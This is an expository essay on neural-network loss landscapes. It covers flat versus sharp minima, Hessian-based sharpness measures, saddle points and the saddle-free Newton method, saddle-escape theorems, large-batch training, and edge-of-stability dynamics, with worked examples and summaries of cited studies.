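# Flat Minima, Saddle Points and Robustness: Whether Training Methods Should Target the Shape of the Loss Landscape

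## Loss surfaces, curvature and three kinds of robustness

The loss landscape of a neural network is its training loss viewed as a surface over all possible settings of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large language model has many billions of weights. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training examples on average, and training is a search for weights that make it small. From about 2014, researchers proposed that the shape of this surface explains why such a simple search succeeds and why the resulting networks work on data outside the training set. Some also built training methods that aim for a particular shape, most often a flat minimum, which is a low place on the surface where small changes to the weights leave the loss low. The idea of targeting flat minima dates from the 1990s.

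### A surface over two weights

Nearly all training uses some form of gradient descent. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight. Gradient descent repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Computing the gradient over a whole data set takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a minibatch, a small random sample of examples. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the typical size. Estimating the gradient this way adds some noise to every step.

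A network with one input x and two weights in series outputs w₁w₂x. If its only training example is x = 1 with correct output 1, the squared-error loss is L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At the weights (2, 1), the output is 2, the loss is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient descent step moves the weights to (1.9, 0.8), where the output is 1.52 and the loss is about 0.135.

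The Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which measure curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j changes. For this network, the rows are (w₂², 2w₁w₂ − 1) and (2w₁w₂ − 1, w₁²). Every Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, along which it multiplies any vector by a fixed number, called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the surface in the direction of its eigenvector.

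At (1, 1) the loss and gradient are both zero, and all four entries of the Hessian equal 1. The eigenvalues are 2, for raising both weights equally, and 0, for raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. This point lies on a curve of minima, since any pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits the example perfectly. The curvature varies along that curve, although the function the model computes stays the same. At (0, 0) the gradient is also zero, but the eigenvalues are +1 and −1. Moving the weights in opposite directions raises the loss and moving them together lowers it, so the origin is a saddle point.

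According to Grosse's lecture notes, *Taylor Approximations*, the Hessian of a large network during training usually has a few large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign and a great many zeros. Drawings of bowls and valleys don't show this pattern. Even at the sharp minima that Keskar and colleagues examined, the loss rose steeply along only about 5% of dimensions.

### What "flat" means

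Suppose the weights change from w to w + d. Follow the straight line between the two points by writing φ(t) = L(w + td), with t running from 0 to 1. The chain rule gives φ′(0) = g·d, where g is the gradient, and φ″(0) = dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian. The ordinary Taylor expansion in one variable then yields

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd,

with an error that shrinks faster than the square of the length of d. For the step above, from (2, 1) to (1.9, 0.8), the three terms are 0.5, −0.5 and 0.145. They predict a loss of 0.145 against the true 0.135.

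At a minimum, g is zero, so only the last term is left. A change of length r along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λr². A minimum is flat if this rise stays small, and sharp if it does not. From (1, 1), a move of length 0.1 in the steep direction raises the loss by about 0.01, while a move of the same length in the other direction raises it by almost nothing.

The expansion also ties curvature to the learning rate. At distance u from a minimum, along a direction with curvature λ, the slope is λu, so a step with learning rate η takes u to (1 − ηλ)u. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step lands farther from the minimum, on the opposite side. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual course under a constant learning rate: the largest eigenvalue drops early, climbs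 to roughly 2/η and then oscillates there, a regime called the edge of stability. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold to explain why engineers start training language models with a small learning rate. The largest eigenvalues began high and fell steeply, and runs that raised the rate too soon had spikes and plateaus in the loss. Curvature is therefore a good guide to whether a training step will overshoot, but it is much less settled whether it is also a guide to the quality of the finished network.

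The Hessian of a network with a billion weights would have 10¹⁸ entries, too many to write out, so researchers use several different measures that each summarize it in one number. The table applies four of these measures to two imaginary minima with two weights each. The Hessian has eigenvalues 10 and 0 at minimum A, and 6 and 6 at minimum B. The perturbation size ρ is 0.1.

| Measure of sharpness | Value near a minimum | A | B |
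|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | λₘₐₓ | 10 | 6 |
| Trace (sum of all eigenvalues) | tr H | 10 | 12 |
| Worst rise in loss within radius ρ | about ½ρ²λₘₐₓ | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Average rise under random noise with standard deviation ρ per weight | about ½ρ² tr H | 0.05 | 0.06 |

A is the sharper minimum by the first and third measures, and B is sharper by the other two. The approximations hold for small ρ, and Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) derive them in a more general form in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. The choice of measure also matters for training. Wen, Ma and Li (2022) proved in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* that, among minima, penalizing the worst rise favors a small largest eigenvalue and penalizing the average rise favors a small trace. The gradient direction looks like an easily computed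 substitute for the worst direction, but penalizing the rise along it favors a small value of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue.

Evidence from large models is limited because measuring their curvature takes a lot of computation. Algorithms can find the largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, without forming the matrix, but Kalra and colleagues note that this method is poorly suited to the software that trains large models, and that most studies have stayed near 10 million weights. They instead search for the smallest learning rate η at which the next step would raise the loss, and report 2/η. This takes five or six evaluations of the loss, and they applied it to models of up to 7 billion weights. It measures curvature along the direction of the next step, which for plain gradient descent cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue as long as the quadratic expansion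 holds.

### Why flat minima might generalize

Generalization is performance on new data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) made the original case for expecting it at flat minima, based on the length of the message needed to send someone a trained network. Every weight needs many digits at a sharp minimum, because a small rounding error spoils the outputs, but only a few digits at a flat one.

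They made this exact by drawing a box around the weights. Each side of the box shows how far one weight can move, while all the others move too, before the outputs change by more than a set tolerance. The number of bits needed to specify the weights is, up to a constant, minus the sum of the logarithms of these allowed movements. In their experiments, weights lay between −30 and 30. Specifying a weight to within 0.01 takes about 12 halvings of that interval, and so 12 bits, while specifying it to within 1 takes about 5. A second condition requires the movements of different weights to disturb the outputs equally, because that shape gives the shortest expected description for a box of given volume.

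The inference that shorter messages give better predictions relies on the minimum description length principle, which says that the best model of some data minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) had already applied this principle to networks. A network that can be described in few bits can store few of the chance details of its training sample.

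To test the argument, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber trained networks to minimize error and description length together. One task was to tell which side of a line a point lay on, given 200 noisy training examples. The lowest possible error rate on test points was 9.27%. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while ten trained for flatness ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. Training for flatness was clearly better here, but the task suited it because only one of the two inputs mattered, and the method had removed all but one of the hidden units. On predicting a German stock index from 24 quarterly examples, it scored 43.62 on their profit-like measure, compared with 43.49 for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

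Their argument assumes that some target functions are more likely than others. If all possible target functions were equally likely, they wrote, no algorithm could be expected to do better than one that merely reduces training error, but the real world seems to favor simple solutions. An earlier conference paper, *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, states a further premise, "closeness", which requires a minimum of the training error to lie near weights that the full data would also make probable.

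A second and more popular argument uses the geometry without counting bits. The loss on new data is also a surface over the weights, similar to the training surface but slightly shifted. In *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) plotted both surfaces for an image classifier, on planes through three points of a training run, and found that they had similar shapes but did not line up. Suppose that along one direction the training loss is ½λu² and the test loss is the same curve moved sideways by s. The test loss at the training minimum is then ½λs². With s = 0.1, that is 0.5 if λ is 100 and 0.005 if λ is 1.

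The picture assumes that new data shift the loss surface sideways by an amount that does not depend on the curvature. New data could equally well tilt the surface, adding a term eu to the loss. The test minimum then lies at a distance of e/λ from the training minimum, and the test loss at the training minimum is higher by e²/(2λ), a gap that is larger in flat directions. Plots of the loss on a few planes cannot show which description is more accurate across millions of dimensions.

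### Robust to what?

"Robustness" has at least three meanings in this literature, and flatness stands in a different relation to each.

Flatness measures robustness to changes in the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called their first flatness requirement a robustness or fault tolerance condition. This robustness is directly useful in quantization, which rounds weights to a coarse grid so that a model takes less memory. If the grid has spacing q and the rounding errors behave like independent uniform noise, each has variance q²/12, and the expansion predicts an average rise in loss of about q² tr H/24. The guarantee covers only small changes of the kind that the chosen measure samples, and only their effect on the loss from which the Hessian was computed. It may not hold for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a new task, which can move weights a long way in one particular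 direction.

Robustness to new data needs an additional argument, such as the two above or a mathematical bound. According to *Flatness and Generalization* (2026), most bounds based on flatness either use the stability of minima under the training algorithm or are "PAC-Bayes" bounds, which cap the average test loss of randomly perturbed weights. Takeishi (2026) proves a version of the latter in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, where the cap is the worst training loss near the chosen weights plus a complexity term that grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as the number of examples increases. A flat minimum keeps the worst nearby training loss small but doesn't reduce the complexity term.

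Flatness alone can mislead. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows this with logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification. The loss approaches zero as the network's outputs become more extreme in the direction of the training labels. Its curvature with respect to the output also approaches zero, and is about 0.00005 at an output of 10. A network can therefore reach an arbitrarily flat minimum by memorizing wrong labels with extreme confidence. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not end up at such solutions, especially when examples were plentiful, so they may be more of an obstacle to proving that flatness implies generalization than a problem in ordinary training.

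The last meaning is robustness to changed inputs. The change may be natural, as when a model trained on daytime photographs is used on night scenes (a distribution shift), or deliberate, as in an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021) links sensitivity to weights with sensitivity to inputs through the first layer, which multiplies the two. If W is the matrix of first-layer weights, changing the input x by a small amount a changes the layer's result by Wa. Adding the matrix Waxᵀ/‖x‖² to W has the same effect on that input. A network insensitive to small changes in W is thus, to some degree, insensitive to small changes in x. But the sharpness of the training loss is an average over examples, while an attacker can pick a different a for each input. The weight change that reproduces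 one attack also affects every other example differently.

A method that lowers sharpness makes a model more robust to the weight changes its sharpness measure covers, more or less by construction. The case for targeting the shape of the loss surface depends on whether the method also lowers error on new data or changed inputs, and on whether the change in geometry causes that improvement or something else the method altered does. Even for robustness to weight changes, the case depends on whether tolerance of small perturbations extends to the larger and more directed changes that models undergo in use.

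## Saddle points and the saddle-free Newton method

A training method that targets the loss surface need not aim for flat minima. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, argued that saddle points are the main thing slowing training down, and proposed a method for leaving them quickly. The older worry was that gradient descent would get stuck in a bad local minimum, a point lower than its surroundings but much higher than the best the network can do. ("Saddle point" has a different sense in adversarial training, where it means the solution of a min–max problem.)

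### Why high dimensions favor saddles

A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It can be a minimum only if the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, meaning that the loss surface doesn't curve downward in any direction. If the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin flip, one critical point in 1,024 would be a minimum with ten weights, and about one in 10³⁰ with 100 weights. Nearly all the others would be saddles, with both positive and negative eigenvalues.

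Dauphin and colleagues took a more careful version of this argument from the physicists Bray and Dean, who in 2007 studied random Gaussian functions of many variables. The eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix form a semicircle centered on zero. At a critical point of a random Gaussian function, the semicircle is shifted by an amount that depends on the function's value there. Near the global minimum all the eigenvalues are positive, and the fraction that are negative, called the index, rises with the function's value. Exceptions become exponentially rare as the number of variables grows. If networks behave this way, a critical point with a high loss almost certainly has a direction in which the loss falls, and a local minimum almost certainly has a loss close to the best possible. Saddles with a high loss also have many eigenvalues near zero, so they sit on plateaus where gradient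 descent moves slowly and the training curve looks as if it has reached a local minimum.

The prediction's weak point is its assumption of randomness, because a network's layers and data give its loss a lot of structure. Dauphin and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks, using images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. For the digits, they ran 200 searches for critical points, half starting near the path of earlier training runs and half from random weights. The index rose with the loss, as predicted, but the eigenvalues did not follow the semicircle and had a large cluster at zero.

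### Dividing by the absolute curvature

Newton's method is the classical way to use curvature in optimization. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, it divides the slope by the eigenvalue, which gives longer steps where the surface curves gently and shorter ones where it curves sharply. This works well near a minimum but fails near a saddle. For example, the function f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² has a saddle at the origin and falls away on both sides along the y axis. Its gradient is (x, −y), and its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. Dividing by −1 turns the downhill step along the y axis into an uphill one. Newton's method therefore subtracts x/1 from x and (−y)/(−1) from y, and lands exactly on the saddle.

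The saddle-free Newton method divides each gradient component by the absolute value of the corresponding eigenvalue. From (x, y), it subtracts x from x and −y from y, which gives (0, 2y). The distance from the saddle along y doubles with every step, so a start at y = 10⁻⁶ reaches 1 in 20 steps.

Plain gradient descent also moves in the right direction, but more slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, y grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and takes about 145 steps to get from 10⁻⁶ to 1. This delay is modest, and starting a million times closer to the saddle would only double it. Weak curvature slows gradient descent more. If the second eigenvalue were −0.01, y would grow by 0.1% per step and need about 13,800 steps, while saddle-free Newton would still need 20.

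Others had already suggested taking the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues as a heuristic. Dauphin and colleagues derived the idea by asking how far one can trust a linear approximation of the loss, a question that also makes sense far from any critical point. For a step d, the linear and quadratic approximations differ by ½|dᵀHd|, where H is the Hessian. Limiting this difference directly is hard, so they used a stricter limit on dᵀ|H|d, where |H| is the Hessian with each eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. The step that lowers the linear approximation most within this limit is proportional to −|H|⁻¹g, where g is the gradient.

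On the shrunken images, SGD, a damped Newton method and saddle-free Newton did about equally well with the smallest networks, but saddle-free Newton outperformed the other two as the networks grew. Larger models required an approximation that computes curvature in only a limited number of directions. For a network with seven hidden layers that learned to compress and reconstruct digits, it used 500 directions. SGD stalled on this network at a mean squared error of 1.0, and switching to saddle-free Newton reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69. Saddle-free Newton also restarted progress in a recurrent network with 120 hidden units that predicted text one character at a time.

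These numbers are all training errors. They also don't show whether a saddle caused the stall, because dividing by the absolute curvature speeds up progress along gentle upward-curving directions too. There is some evidence that a saddle was the cause in the recurrent network, where a Newton method without the absolute values didn't help much from the same starting point.

### What the escape theorems prove

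In the two-variable example, gradient descent converges to the saddle only if it starts with y exactly equal to zero. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that this is typical if the saddle is strict, meaning that at least one eigenvalue is negative, and the learning rate is below 1/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. The starting points that lead to the saddle then have zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of converging to it. The theorem puts no limit on how long the escape takes.

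*Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) had already found such a limit for SGD with extra random noise at every step. The result requires a smooth, bounded loss on which every point has a sizable gradient, a clearly negative eigenvalue, or a bowl-shaped minimum nearby. The method then gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the number of weights, d. But the polynomial is of at least fourth degree, and for a million weights d⁴ is 10²⁴.

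Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, reduced the dependence on d to log⁴ d. Their algorithm adds noise only when the gradient is small and it has not added any recently. This is enough because the points from which gradient descent gets stuck form a thin band around the saddle, and a small random push is very unlikely to land inside it. The algorithm reaches a point where the gradient is at most ε and no Hessian eigenvalue is far below zero. This takes about as many steps as gradient descent needs just to make the gradient that small. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) extends the result to stochastic gradients, but needs about 1/ε⁴ steps instead of 1/ε², and d times as many if the stochastic gradients are not smooth.

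The noise matters in the worst case. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function on which gradient descent has to pass d saddles in a row. The two-variable example shows why this is slow. During the 145 steps in which y grows to 1, x shrinks by a factor of about four million. If x is the direction that leads away from the next saddle, gradient descent arrives there with much less displacement in that direction, takes longer to escape, and arrives at the following saddle with even less. The total time grows exponentially with d, whereas the version with added noise takes about the same time at each saddle. Minibatches already supply noise, but Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs need noise that varies in every direction, and minibatch noise often doesn't.

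A larger gap between the theorems and deep networks is that the theorems guarantee arrival near a local minimum only if the saddles are strict. Adding a third weight to the two-weight network from the previous section breaks that condition. The loss becomes ½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and the origin is still a saddle, but every entry of the Hessian there is zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes about ten million steps to escape if all three weights start at 10⁻⁶, compared with about a hundred if they start at 0.1. Whether saddles slow training therefore depends heavily on where training starts.

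### Evidence from trained networks

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, looked for obstacles in seven kinds of model that were known to train well. They measured the loss along the straight line from each network's initial weights to its final ones. In most cases the loss was flat at first and then fell steadily. A convolutional network had a low barrier near its initial weights, and one generative model had a bad local minimum on the line, which SGD had passed at a distance. They also examined the path SGD actually took, which sometimes had to follow a ravine, but they never found evidence that a saddle or a local minimum had slowed it. They attributed the difficulty to noisy gradient estimates and poor conditioning, which means that curvature differs so much between directions that a learning rate safe for the steepest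 direction is far too small for the gentlest.

The straight line turned out to be a weak test. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) found the same smooth descent for MNIST, but in larger, more modern settings the loss stayed high until near the end of the line. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, found that the shape of the loss along the line did not indicate how test accuracy changed, and doubted that barriers along it are much use for judging whether training succeeds. The finding about the actual SGD path doesn't rely on the line, but Goodfellow and colleagues noted that SGD may work well only on problems without such obstacles.

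Dauphin and colleagues' evidence has a more basic problem. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Wadia and colleagues, 2020) showed that the usual methods for finding critical points often stop at points that are not critical. These methods look for places where the gradient gets smaller, and can get trapped where it is smaller than at nearby points but not zero. One of the paper's examples, reduced to a single variable, is f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 the slope is about 3.3, but the curvature is zero and the slope is larger on either side, so a search that starts nearby can settle there. Frye and colleagues call such places gradient-flat.

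Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on a small network trained on digits shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Only 14 reached likely critical points, 28 ended in gradient-flat regions, and the other 58 did neither. Yet plotting loss against index for the most gradient-flat points of each run gave the same rising curve that Dauphin and colleagues had reported. The few likely critical points did not lie on that curve. They all had a low index and the same loss as a network whose weights are all zero. Dauphin and colleagues had not reported how small the gradient had to be for a point to count as critical, and Frye and colleagues noted that the Dauphin paper's saddle-free Newton run seemed to stop with a gradient norm of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. The curve is therefore poor evidence that saddles fill the loss surface of a nonlinear network. It does hold for linear networks, where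 exact formulas give the critical points and the searches find them.

### Saddles and the order of learning

More recently, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) used saddles to explain what a network learns first. Its explanation starts from the fact that two hidden units with identical weights get identical gradients, so they stay identical under gradient descent with very small steps. A wide network full of duplicate or inactive units behaves like a narrow one. When the narrow network cannot improve further, the wide one is also at a critical point. This point is usually a saddle, because putting another unit to use would lower the loss.

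If the initial weights are small, training can visit these saddles one after another. In a linear network, each pattern in the data grows exponentially at a rate set by its strength. With two patterns of strengths 2 and 1 and initial weights of about 10⁻⁶, the weaker one has only reached about 10⁻³ when the stronger one is fully learned. The loss then stays on a plateau until the second pattern catches up. Zhang and colleagues find the same stepwise learning in several architectures. Each step adds a kink in the function for ReLU networks, a kernel for convolutional networks, or an attention head for simplified transformers. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) also describes attention heads that become active one at a time, each learning the strongest remaining feature. For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot prove in *Saddle-To-Saddle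 Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) that the best route away from the origin is close to low-rank in the deeper layers, so it also starts with something simple. The same architectures can train smoothly from a different initialization.

Saddle-free Newton never became a standard training method. Lee and colleagues gave one reason early on, which is that the computation per step in such curvature-based methods grows with the square or cube of the number of weights. Adam, which rescales each weight's step using its recent gradients, has long been the usual choice, and it may handle saddles well anyway. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, analyze sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam that moves every weight by a fixed amount regardless of its gradient's size. In the three-weight example, sign descent would leave the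 saddle in about ten steps instead of ten million. Their theory covers only very simple networks, but they also fine-tuned vision and language models and concluded that escaping saddles is a central difficulty in fine-tuning because it uses small learning rates. Their work is the best current reason to think that Goodfellow and colleagues dismissed saddles too quickly.

Escaping saddle points faster speeds up training but does not necessarily improve the finished model. Dauphin and colleagues did not measure error on new data, and the escape theorems concern only the loss being minimized. In studies of the finished model, avoiding saddles has sometimes made it worse. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines Muon, an optimizer used for DeepSeek-V4 that makes equally large updates in every direction in which a layer's gradient acts. The simplified version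 it analyzes bypasses the saddles and learns all patterns at once, so it no longer tends to learn simple solutions first.

In one test, a small transformer was trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on steps of −2. When trained with SGD, it did nearly as well on steps of −2 as on steps of 2, but when trained with Muon, it did badly. In another test, seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output shared one hidden layer, and training covered only some of the pairings. SGD found the common rule and handled the missing pairings. The simplified Muon also fitted the training pairings perfectly, but memorized them separately.

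The results were mixed when they added a misleading clue to the data, a single pixel whose position revealed the digit in the image. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied more on the digit's shape and did better than Muon on images without the clue. When the pixel was bright, the clue became the simplest thing to learn, and Muon did better. Robustness to this kind of distribution shift depended on whether the simplest pattern in the data was the right one. These were all toy problems, and the comparison will be hard to repeat on a large language model because plain SGD is too unstable at that scale.

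## Large-batch training and the sharp-minima explanation

Large batches are a more common way to speed up training than escaping saddles. Separate processors can compute the gradients of different examples at the same time, so with enough processors a batch of 5,000 takes little longer than a batch of 256. Training then goes through the data in far fewer steps. But networks trained this way often did worse on new data, by up to 5 percentage points. Keskar and colleagues proposed that large batches lead training into sharp minima, and that the sharpness causes the extra errors.

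### Six networks and two batch sizes

They trained each of six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and with batches of 10% of the training data, which came to between 5,000 and 72,000 examples. Two were fully connected networks, one for the MNIST digits and one for speech sounds (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional networks, one shallow and one deep for each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. All runs used Adam and continued until the loss stopped improving, and the results are averages over five random starting points.

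Their sharpness measure is based on the largest rise in loss within a small box around the final weights. Each weight w can move by up to ε(|w| + 1), where ε is 0.001. They ran a short search for the highest loss in the box, divided the rise by one plus the original loss, and multiplied by 100.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
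|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

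A sharpness of 925 means that the loss rose by more than 9 inside the box, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate for every network, but a larger increase in sharpness didn't always come with a larger drop in accuracy. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose about 107-fold in the deep network and 25-fold in the shallow one, yet the deep network lost less accuracy.

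Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had learned their training data. Their test accuracy did not peak and then decline, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. A minibatch gradient differs from the full gradient by a random error whose variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so going from 256 examples to 5,000 cuts it to about a twentieth. In their account, small-batch noise keeps pushing the weights out of sharp minima until they reach one flat enough that the noise no longer dislodges them, whereas large-batch training stays in the first minimum it enters.

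To test this, they trained with small batches for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data) and started a large-batch run from the weights reached after each epoch. Switching after only a few epochs gave sharp, inaccurate solutions, while switching later gave flatter and more accurate ones, as if the small batches had already found a flat region. The small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times as far from the initial weights as the large-batch ones.

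The paper's appendix contains evidence against the last step of the argument, that sharpness causes higher error. When Keskar and colleagues added shifted, rotated and flipped copies of the images, large batches did about as well as small ones. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.26% accuracy with large batches and 89.82% with small ones, yet its large-batch sharpness was 469, more than 50 times the small-batch value in the table. In another test, they changed large-batch training to make fuller use of each batch before moving to the next. Accuracy on TIMIT rose from 59.45% to 61.94% while sharpness tripled, from 311 to 928. They concluded that these remedies were incomplete because the minima remained sharp. But if accuracy can recover while the minima stay sharp, sharpness is unlikely to be the main cause of the accuracy gap.

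### Closing the gap

Over the same number of epochs, a batch size of 4,096 gives 1/32 as many weight updates as a batch size of 128. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) argued that this shortage of updates was the real problem, and they corrected for it in three stages.

The first change was a higher learning rate. The random part of an update has a variance proportional to η²/M, where η is the learning rate and M the batch size. Keeping this variance constant requires η to grow with the square root of M, so a batch 32 times larger needs a learning rate about 5.7 times higher. The second change was to batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values using their mean and variance over the batch. These statistics were computed over groups of 128 examples even when the batch was larger. The third change was to train for more epochs, so that large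 and small batches made the same number of updates.

For a 44-layer residual network (ResNet) on CIFAR-10, increasing the batch size from 128 to 4,096 cut accuracy from 92.83% to 86.10%. The higher learning rate raised it to 89.30%, adding the change to batch normalization raised it to 90.50%, and adding the extra updates raised it to 93.07%. With all three changes, large-batch training beat small-batch training in five of six combinations of network and data, and fell 0.13 points short in the other.

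Keskar and colleagues had also trained without a time limit, stopping only when the loss no longer improved. But Hoffer and colleagues found that continuing at the initial high learning rate improved the final accuracy even after validation error, measured on held-out examples, had stopped falling. The benefit appeared only after they lowered the learning rate.

Their results show that large batches need not cause the gap, but they do not rule out noise or flatness as causes. The higher learning rate restored the noise that the large batch had removed, and their explanation still assumed that flat minima generalize better. They found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and reasoned that reaching a wide valley therefore takes a very large number of updates.

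Matching the number of updates also gives up the speed that large batches were meant to provide. Hoffer and colleagues report that Goyal and colleagues solved this problem in 2017 for a residual network on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. Goyal and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, after a warmup period at lower rates. This rule worked less well on CIFAR-10 and for some other networks on ImageNet, so the right adjustment depends on the task. In 2018, Shallue and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each batch size and found no evidence that larger batches hurt performance on new data. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from settings that suited small batches.

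Experiments without minibatches weaken the noise explanation. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) cites work by Geiping and colleagues, who matched the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient over the whole training set. Minibatch noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization. However, Geiping and colleagues added explicit regularization, so noise may still provide a similar benefit in ordinary training.

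### How the learning rate limits curvature

Most of these remedies change the learning rate η, which also limits curvature. Along a direction with curvature λ, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so training is stable only if λ is below 2/η.

With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. At λ = 190, each step multiplies u by −0.9, so the weight crosses the minimum at every step but gets closer to it. At λ = 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. In a quadratic loss with many weights, the distance along each eigenvector follows this rule separately, so training is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below the limit.

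In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) studied gradient descent on the non-quadratic loss of a real network. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent and η = 0.01. The largest eigenvalue climbed steadily to 200, a rise they call progressive sharpening. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, as the formula predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But training did not diverge. The eigenvalue stayed at 200 or just above it while the loss continued to fall, with many small rises. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in another run, the eigenvalue immediately climbed again until it reached the new limit.

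In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the largest eigenvalue rose from about 6 to 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, which puts the limit at 12.5, training took 329 steps.

The two-weight network with loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² shows how training can cross the limit and recover. At a minimum, its nonzero eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², so curvature is highest when one weight is much larger than the other. If r = w₁w₂ − 1 is the error in the output, one gradient descent step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²r². So the imbalance between the weights hardly changes while the error is small, but shrinks quickly once the error is large.

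Suppose training starts at (5, 0.21) with η = 0.1. The curvature is about 25, above the limit of 20, so the error grows. After 12 steps the loss has risen from about 0.001 to 8.4. By then the large errors have made the weights more equal, and the oscillation dies out. Training ends near (3.57, 0.28), where the curvature is 12.8. For deep networks, Wang and Roberts cite a related result by Damian and colleagues that the third-order term of the Taylor expansion pushes the weights toward lower curvature during such oscillations.

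Researchers are still working out why curvature climbs and why it stops where it does. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that curvature rises only if it starts below the level at which training would stabilize. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the threshold from a quantity computed on each pair of successive weight settings. The exact 2/η rule applies to full-batch gradient descent. Cohen and colleagues note that with minibatches, the largest eigenvalue doesn't always settle at a fixed value, but higher learning rates and smaller batches both reduce it.

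### Correlation without causation

The two-weight network computes the same function at every minimum, so the high learning rate roughly halved the curvature without changing the network's predictions. In a deep network, a high learning rate also changes which function the network learns, and the new function may be better for reasons unrelated to curvature.

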